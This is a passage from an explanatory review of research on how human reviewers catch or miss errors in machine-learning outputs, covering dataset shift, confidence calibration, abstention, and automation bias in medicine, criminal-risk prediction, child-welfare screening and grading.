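Participants who decided first also became less confident in their first answers as the session went on, although those answers were no less accurate. This drop in confidence was statistically significant by the third block, while the drop in trust was significant only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

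The evidence on timing is weak. Confidence after seeing the recommendation fell from 3.39 to 3.04, about as much as trust did. The researchers also collected ten confidence ratings per block but only two trust ratings, so they measured confidence more precisely and could have detected a similar decline sooner. They call these findings exploratory.

Self-doubt would be a reasonable response to what participants knew, though. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of recordings on her own and believes that the AI is right about 96%, and that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. The chances of the two kinds of disagreement are:

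AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 24%

AI wrong, doctor right: 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%

When she and the AI disagree, the odds are 8 to 1 that the AI is right, so she should accept its answer every time. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is right, so she should keep her own answer every time. The right response depends on the AI's current accuracy, which she doesn't know.

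The experiment left out much of the information doctors normally use, such as vital signs and contact with the patient. The published sequence of a trial also includes no feedback on which answers were right. The blocks always came in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues can't rule out order effects such as tiredness. They also can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs. Work experience made no difference to the results, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to settle whether it matters.

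These limits mean the study could understate or overstate how often doctors would notice a failing model in practice. A doctor on a ward might learn from a later scan that the AI had missed a murmur. But she would also have less time for each case, and most dataset shifts are far less dramatic than a drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slide from 90% to 80% over a year would be much harder for her to notice.

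### Unfamiliar defendants and short biographies

When a model fails because a case is unlike its training data, a reviewer might have an advantage, since people can often tell that a case is unusual. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this idea on three datasets. Two contain records of criminal defendants. For ICPSR, with 40,551 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009, participants predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. For COMPAS, with 7,214 defendants, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third, BIOS, contains online biographies, and participants chose which of five professions each person had.

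The researchers trained a simple linear model on part of each dataset: defendants aged 25 or over in ICPSR, defendants aged 26 or over in COMPAS, and biographies of at least 281 characters in BIOS. They used the younger defendants and shorter biographies as out-of-distribution cases. They chose the cutoffs to make the model's accuracy differ as much as possible between in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases.

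The researchers recruited 1,296 crowd workers for each dataset and divided them into six groups. Each person judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. Three groups saw the model's prediction and some form of explanation while deciding. Two groups decided without seeing the prediction, but had first practised on a few examples that came with predictions and explanations. The sixth group had no help from the model at any point and served as the baseline.

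| Dataset | People alone, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, all six groups did worse than the model on every dataset. On unfamiliar defendants, they did about as well as the model because its accuracy fell further than theirs, but no group did significantly better. On short biographies, which were also unfamiliar, they still did significantly worse than the model, but by less than on long ones.

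Liu and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the model's wrong predictions, to see whether they had recognised its errors. In the ICPSR data, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. The researchers suggested that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases such as these.

But three of those groups couldn't see the predictions when they answered, so they can't have been rejecting them. Their answers matched the model's errors less often for young defendants than for older ones, so at least some of the difference would have appeared even if nobody had noticed the model failing. In COMPAS, only three of the six groups agreed significantly less with wrong predictions for young defendants, and only one of those three could see the predictions.

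When the defendant was young, the ICPSR groups that saw predictions overrode more right predictions as well as more wrong ones, so they may simply have been more suspicious of the predictions. A better test is whether people agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones. In both ICPSR and COMPAS, only one of the three groups that saw predictions clearly did so for young defendants, and none did for older defendants. One ICPSR group agreed significantly more often with wrong predictions than with right ones.

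In BIOS, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar, short biographies, even though it was less accurate on them. Most of the increase came from agreement with correct predictions. Among the groups that saw predictions, agreement with wrong ones did not differ significantly between short and long biographies.

Liu and colleagues think this happens because a long biography makes people feel sure of their own answer, so they overrule the model even when it is right, while a short one leaves them unsure and more willing to follow it. This fits with interviews before the main experiment, in which 15 student volunteers were more confident about professions than about defendants. However, people who never saw the model, and so couldn't have been following it, also agreed with its right predictions more often on short biographies. Working alone, people got 68.4%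 of short biographies right and 63.5% of long ones. The short biographies may have been easier for people, perhaps because they contained fewer distractions.

Seeing the predictions could also make people repeat the model's mistakes. On short biographies, each of the three groups that saw predictions gave the model's wrong answers more often than the three groups that didn't. The predictions still improved people's accuracy on biographies overall, because most predictions were right. They did not significantly change accuracy on defendants.

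Liu and colleagues gave some participants interactive explanations, hoping these would help them see where the model was going wrong. These participants could, for example, change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests, or delete words from a biography, and watch how the prediction changed. They were no more accurate than people who saw a fixed display of the important features, and they accepted wrong predictions just as often. In the two defendant datasets, they nevertheless rated the help as more useful.

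The tools may have drawn attention to the wrong features. When the researchers asked participants which features had most influenced their decisions, those who had used the tools with ICPSR were more likely than others to name age and type of offence and less likely to name earlier convictions, one of the three best predictors. With COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race did help to predict reoffending in that dataset, so naming it had some statistical basis, but the researchers worry that the tools reinforce existing biases.

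### Child-welfare calls with faulty scores

Experienced workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a system that really was faulty. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. The tool flags a report if the score for a child's risk of ending up in care is 18 or more, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

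It later emerged that the tool had been miscalculating some scores because its database queries sometimes returned zero instead of a family's actual history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the months before the tool was introduced.

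Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and around 30% when it was not. They seem to have had good reason, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that score range.

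Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, though they could have dropped these with a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers distinguished inflated scores from correct ones.

The tool changed workers' decisions, which matters because workers who ignored it altogether would also appear to resist its errors. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Yet among reports that deserved a flag after August 2016, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low. It's hard to see how the scores could have raised the group's rate by 13 points if they made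 no difference within the group. Perhaps the tool's arrival made workers examine the records more closely, but the study can't show whether it did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call a score wrong if it differs from their recalculation, and most of the differences were small. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to what a particular child needs. The recalculation also used some information that had changed since the call, such as which adult was the alleged perpetrator. A worker might have learned this on the phone, when the model did not have it. The researchers think such changes affected the scores much less than the faulty queries did.

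### What the call workers could see

The call workers could check the score against what the caller told them and against the county's records, which still contained the correct history. If the tool had counted zero earlier reports about a family, a worker could see several in the file. The workers had also done the job without a score before August 2016, so they knew how to read those files.

Participants in the experiments had almost no such information. Those in the heart-sound experiment knew the patient's sex and age group and where on the chest the recording was made, but otherwise had only the recording and its graphs. In the ICPSR and COMPAS experiments, participants saw the same seven facts about a defendant that the model used. They could weigh those facts differently, but they had no other information to help them catch an error.

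The direction of the errors that workers caught fits this explanation. A missing history would usually make a family look safer than it was, and workers could then see evidence in the file that the score was too low. When a score was too high, they may have had no such clear evidence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the records was a key factor, but they studied past decisions and couldn't vary what workers saw. Unlike the experimental participants, the workers were also trained professionals who had supervisors and made decisions about real children. The researchers ask whether people who joined the hotline after the tool arrived, and never learned to work without it, would catch as many errors.

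Even if the explanation is right, it applies best to faults like this one, where the model received a corrupted copy of correct records and a careful worker could find the discrepancy. After a concept shift, where the link between inputs and outcomes changes, the model may receive exactly what is in the file, so rereading the file would reveal no discrepancy. The worker might still learn something useful from the caller.

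### Spotting an error and noticing a change

The hotline workers corrected many individual decisions, but there is no sign that they discovered the fault in the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. A worker who sees a low score for a family with a long history can correct that one decision by sending the report for investigation. To realise that the tool is broken, she has to connect that score with others like it, and perhaps ask whether her colleagues have seen similar ones.

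Spotting a wrong output and realising that the system has changed are therefore separate abilities. Spotting a wrong output requires knowledge about the particular case. A reviewer who is poor at this can still benefit from realising that the system has changed, which requires comparing many cases. In the last block of heart sounds, a participant who realised that the AI was failing could have ignored it and returned to his unassisted accuracy without getting any better at hearing murmurs.

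Without feedback, the main evidence of a change is how often the reviewer and the model disagree. If the model is right with probability *a*, the reviewer alone is right with probability *u*, and their errors are unrelated, then on yes/no questions:

share of disagreements = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

For a doctor who is right 75% of the time on her own, the four blocks of heart sounds would look like this:

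| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 7.5 |

When an AI's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time disagrees with it only 15 points more often. In general, the rise in disagreement is 2*u* − 1 times the fall in accuracy, where *u* is the reviewer's own accuracy. The rise is therefore a fifth of the fall for a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who is guessing. The change may be even harder to notice if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

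Someone who knew the outcomes would need about nine cases to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, by the approximation used earlier. The doctor who can only count disagreements would need about 60, and each block of the experiment had ten. It's not surprising if participants missed the first decline. Missing the decline in the last block is harder to excuse, since about six cases would have been enough for someone counting disagreements. But even a doctor who counted carefully could not tell from the disagreements alone whether the AI's judgment had got worse or her own had.

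An organisation can log its reviewers' overrides and watch for a change in the rate. This is easy and doesn't require known outcomes, but it can mislead. In the biography study, people agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies, where its accuracy was about seven percentage points lower. A manager who saw overrides fall after an influx of short biographies might conclude that the model had improved.

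Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions across many cases, and that they should share responsibility for doing so. Software can also warn the person making the decision. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, published in 2021, describes methods that measure how far a case lies from a health model's training data and turn that distance into a score for users. In its user study, participants relied on the model's results when the score was high and disregarded them when it was low.

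People can evidently act on a warning they could not have produced themselves. But this kind of score measures how familiar a case looks, and a model can also be wrong about familiar cases. At the hotline, a family whose history had disappeared from the tool's inputs would have looked much like any family without a history, so it would probably have received a reassuring score.

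## What do reviewers do with uncertain predictions?

Many models attach a probability to each output, so a moderator might see "hate speech, 90%" instead of just a flag. This figure, called the model's confidence, is easy to display because the model computes it anyway. It could solve the reviewer's main problem, knowing which outputs to doubt, by letting her pass quickly over the flags at 99% and spend her time on those at 55%. That works only if the figure is accurate and she uses it sensibly.

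### Where the confidence figure comes from

A neural network that sorts posts into "hate speech" and "acceptable" first computes a raw score, *z*, for each category. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in category *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Raw scores of 2.2 for hate speech and 0 for acceptable give 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

The formula does not guarantee that flags at 90% are right 90% of the time. A model has good confidence calibration when, at every level of confidence, its stated confidence matches the share of outputs that prove right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. An overconfident model might predict rain with 90% confidence but be right only 70% of the time.

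The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a developer takes outputs with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by stated confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in bin *m* and *n* is the total, so large bins count for more. An ECE of 0 means the two figures match in every bin.

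Developers can often correct an overconfident model using cases whose outcomes they know. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 turns scores of 2.2 and 0 into 1.1 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 90% to 75% without changing the answer. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve from stated confidence to the observed share of right answers, as long as the curve never slopes downwards. Nizri and colleagues used it on a network that forecast rain, and it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

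A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence figure useful, though. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its figure can't help a reviewer choose what to check. *System Switch* (2026) describes tests of fast models that passed their least confident decisions to a slower one. For the two most accurate models that had no training for the task, this worked no better than passing on decisions at random.

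The expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide problems in a small group, as overall accuracy can. Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses at 90% confidence. It is right in 874 of 950 common cases (92%) and 26 of 50 rare ones (52%). Overall, 900 of the 1,000 diagnoses are right, so the ECE is zero, but 90% confidence is far too high for patients with the rare disease.

### When the errors are in the confident outputs

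A recalibrated confidence figure stays accurate only while new cases resemble the ones developers used to recalibrate it. For example, after a dataset shift, a forum's classifier could produce the same 200 confidence figures as before, even though many more of its confident outputs are now wrong.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right before the shift | Right after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |
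| 75% | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 24 |

Before the shift, every row matches its stated confidence, so the ECE is zero. Afterwards the top row is off by 25 percentage points. It contains half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125.

To save time, the forum asks its moderator to check only outputs with a confidence below 80%. She reads 100 posts before the shift and 100 after it, and even if she makes no mistakes, she finds 31 errors each time. All 25 new errors are among the outputs with 90% confidence, so she sees none of them. Her workload and number of overrides stay the same, and nothing she reads would make her suspect a problem.

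Recomputing the ECE would reveal the shift, but only if outcomes are known. Random checks of confident outputs would need few known outcomes. By the approximation used earlier for falls in accuracy, 13 are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 65%.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A model can be uncertain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar, and Punzi and colleagues treat these as separate reasons for withholding an answer. An ambiguous case lies close to the boundary between two categories, such as a post that could be an insult or a joke between friends. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a post in a dialect the data doesn't include.

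The confidence figure is better at revealing ambiguity than unfamiliarity. If the raw scores for two categories are nearly equal, softmax gives each about 50%. But an unfamiliar case can produce raw scores that lie far apart, and softmax always divides the full 100% among the categories the model knows, so one category can get a high percentage even when none of them fits. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a skin-lesion model that classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, a type of blood-vessel mark.

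The two kinds of case also call for different responses. An ambiguous post may be just as hard for the moderator as for the classifier, unless she knows something about the people involved. An unfamiliar case can be easy for a person; for example, anyone can see that a face isn't a close-up of a mole. But the crowd workers who judged unfamiliar defendants did no better than the model.

The 2021 paper tested several methods of detecting unfamiliar cases, setting each to accept 95% of familiar ones. One method flagged all the faces and more than 99% of a set of everyday pictures, but only 10% of the images from another collection of skin lesions. A second method flagged 26% of that collection. The model was correct on 74% of the images in the collection, compared with 92% of familiar ones. So the methods worked best on pictures a user could have recognised as unsuitable, and missed most of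 the images where a warning would have been most useful.

In the paper's user study, 192 laypeople considered 24 hypothetical results from apps for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Half the results came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, based on how familiar the case was. The score had a medium effect on how much participants trusted a result (0.39 on a correlation-type measure) and a smaller effect on whether they would make a medical decision based on it (0.18). High scores affected trust more than low scores.

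These answers are about imaginary situations, and the researchers didn't measure whether the score led to better decisions. The score's name could also mislead people. The researchers scaled it so that about 95% of familiar cases would score 90 or more, whatever the model's accuracy. The lung-sound model was right about only 78.5% of familiar recordings, so a user who took a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance of being right would trust the model too much.

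### Learning what the figure means

A reviewer who knew that outputs with a stated confidence of 90% were right only 65% of the time could allow for the difference. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to make such a correction. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence figure, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only clue.

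The simulated AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence related to its accuracy differently in each. In the standard group, answers above 50% confidence were mostly right and those below were mostly wrong. The dividing line was 75% in the overconfident group and 25% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

| Confidence figures | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 rounds |
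|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People can learn within minutes to correct a misleading figure. But participants found out after every judgement whether they had been right, which few reviewers do. The figures were also unusually informative, since someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

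They described the learning with a simple equation:

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

In the equation, *c* is the displayed confidence, *v* is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the displayed confidence. Someone who takes the displayed confidence at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and an average *w* of 0.69, so they treated a confidence of 50% as if it meant 65%. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

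In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which means people learned to discount the figures in general. The reversed group had to learn a negative *w*, and 44% of its members failed to get more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed in the reversed group ended with a *w* of about zero, so they had apparently stopped using the figure rather than learning to reverse it.

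### Does a better figure lead to better decisions?

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that studies before 2024 found mixed results from showing people a model's confidence. In one 2020 study, which Nizri and colleagues summarise, seeing the model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance but did not by itself improve their decisions.

Nizri and colleagues ran two experiments on whether calibrating a model's probabilities matters to the people who see them. In the first, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers. They rated 20 applications before and after seeing a model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and gained or lost up to 10 cents on each. In both experiments, some participants saw the model's raw probabilities, others saw calibrated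 ones, and all learned the true outcome after every case.

Calibration had no significant effect on trust, and people's decisions followed calibrated probabilities about as closely as raw ones. But the raw probabilities were off by only about nine percentage points on average for rain and six for loans, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. The result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore a large error.

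A different adjustment did change behaviour. In prospect theory, a description of how people make risky choices, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

In this equation, *w*(*p*) is the weight a person gives to a stated probability *p*. With γ at 0.71, which other researchers had estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. Nizri and colleagues used an approximate inverse of the function to display more extreme figures that would feel like the calibrated probabilities. In both experiments, decisions followed the figures more closely than with calibration alone.

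Reviewers who follow the figures more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, and the main results don't compare the quality of decisions. The adjustment also makes the figures wrong on purpose, since a displayed 90% now stands for a true chance below 80%. However, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people's final answers could become more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggeration can offset people's tendency to give advice too little weight, but it helps only while the advice is good. After a shift, it would push reviewers towards the model's errors.

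*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when a prediction was confident. This is reasonable if the stated confidence is accurate. After the forum's shift, though, the outputs at 90%, with their 35 errors, would get the least scrutiny, even if the moderator officially reviewed every post.

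High AI certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. That difference is small, and people don't always follow the AI when it is confident. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people wrongly rejected the AI's confident verdicts that someone was lying.

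A less detailed figure may be easier to use. In a 2025 experiment, Ruru Hoong and colleagues simplified an AI's risk score by cutting it at a threshold they had derived from theory. Loan specialists made better decisions with the simplified score than with the full score or the loan application alone. However, a threshold has to be in the right place, and a shift can change where that is.

### Warnings about unusual cases

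Confidence figures don't tell a reviewer how far to correct a numerical output, such as a sales forecast. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied this problem in *Warnings and Endorsements* (*Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, 2024). They suspected that people correct a model by similar amounts in all cases, although unfamiliar cases usually need larger corrections.

Suppose a model's forecasts are 2 units too high for ordinary products and 20 too high for unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind can learn the right correction, but someone who sees both and always subtracts 11 will be 9 units off every time.

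This pattern appeared in the first of three online experiments. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind.

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when a case's features were outliers, and others saw an endorsement when the features were ordinary. Warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If the two experiments are comparable, people with both messages would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

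*Warnings and Endorsements* provides stronger evidence than the health-app study because it measures the quality of people's predictions, and its remedy is simple. But its messages depend on the values of a case's features, so after a concept shift an endorsement could encourage a reviewer to leave a bad prediction unchanged.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A model can also withhold its answer when it is uncertain and leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this abstention, selective prediction or deferral. On a forum, for example, the classifier would decide clear cases and send the rest to a moderator.

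Punzi and colleagues describe a standard rule for choosing which cases to pass on. A right output costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and passing the case to a person costs a fixed amount, *R*. If the model's confidence is *p*, it expects to be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − *p*. It should therefore pass the case on when:

1 − *p* > *R*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *R*

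*R* has to include both the reviewer's time and her mistakes. Suppose a moderator gets 15% of the cases passed to her wrong, and the time she spends on each case counts as 5% as bad as an error. Then *R* is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and the classifier should pass on every case where its confidence is below 80%. If *R* were 0.5 or more, a yes/no classifier would never pass anything on, because its confidence in the more likely answer can't fall below 50%.

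A single value of *R* doesn't account for people finding some cases harder than others. "Learning to defer" methods instead estimate whether the model or the particular person is more likely to be right on each case. They need data on that person's past decisions.

The rule fails when the confidence figure is wrong. For the forum's 100 outputs at 90% confidence, the expected loss from answering is 0.1 each, so the classifier keeps them all. Before the shift that is the right choice, since keeping them leads to a total loss of 10 and passing them on would lead to a loss of 20. After the shift, the loss from keeping them is 35, but the classifier still keeps them all because its confidence hasn't changed. It also passes on the same number of cases as before, so the moderator's queue looks normal.

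Rare conditions cause the same problem without any shift. In the earlier example, the model was right in 52% of the rare cases where it stated 90% confidence. Keeping those 50 cases results in 24 errors, while passing them on, with *R* at 0.2, would be equivalent to 10. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which abstention became harmful in this way for under-represented conditions, even though the overall calibration error looked small. It also cites work finding that medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. Separate thresholds for each condition might help, but a hospital needs enough confirmed cases of a rare disease to set one.

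Even when a model withholds its predictions in the right cases, people may decide those cases differently than they would have without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed "the model defers to you" in their place.

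On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions and showing a message instead partly restored their accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians working alone, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily. A real system would presumably do worse than this one, because it would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

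Abstention can also change what people do with the outputs they still receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The AI withheld advice at random, so the advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they spent less effort reconciling it with their own views. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the self-described experts gained by accepting more of it. If they did the same with a model that is often wrong at high confidence, they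 would accept more errors.

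## Why do reviewers accept outputs that are wrong?

Reviewers can accept a wrong output without being careless, because following a very accurate system can be the best they can do. Researchers worry more about reviewers who accept an error despite having the evidence to catch it. A common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

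### Commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran flight simulations with automated aids that sometimes failed. They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the system, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not report it. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy of a harmless spot because an AI marked it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

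In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had an automated monitor that was very reliable but not perfect. When the monitor failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the monitor gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

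The omission result is especially informative because it includes a comparison with people who worked without the monitor. They caught nearly all of the events, which were visible to everyone.

Omissions also happen in office work. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), a review of how people work with generative AI, cites a study of law exams in which people using AI were more likely to miss hidden issues. A reviewer who checks only what such an answer says may find no mistake in it.

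### Wrong advice in medical imaging

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

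| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how well they would have done on those cases without a suggestion, so part of the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right suggestions helped or because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong rating. The experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from AI, not how well any real product works in a hospital.

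*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include a baseline. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but the pattern agrees with the mammogram results.

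Training in how AI works doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and were randomly assigned either error-free advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% with the error-free advice and 73% with the flawed advice. But since both groups had advice, the difference combines the harm done by wrong answers with the loss of help from right ones. Jabbour and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found that clinicians did worse with the AI's predictions than alone on conditions it tended to get wrong.

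### Would any wrong answer do?

People might accept wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because any answer influences them once they have seen it. The second possibility is called anchoring, in which people start from a figure they have just seen and adjust it too little. Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same wrong answer and changing only the source they are told it came from.

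In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, along with a list showing which of its five parts were correct. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

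The main measure was the average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. The original mark was always three points off.

| Original mark | Fair mark | Remaining error, "colleague" | Remaining error, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50. Teachers corrected lenient marks more if they thought the marks came from an algorithm, but this difference was not statistically significant.

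The error that remained under each label was much larger than the difference between the two labels. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still left about 46% of the original error, although the fair mark was easy to work out from the list. For lenient marks, the figure was 64%. Goulas and colleagues attribute this partly to anchoring. But no group marked the work without first seeing the 5, so the experiment can't show how much of the error was due to anchoring. Some teachers may dislike giving a 2 regardless of any mark they have already seen.

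### Why the label mattered for harsh marks

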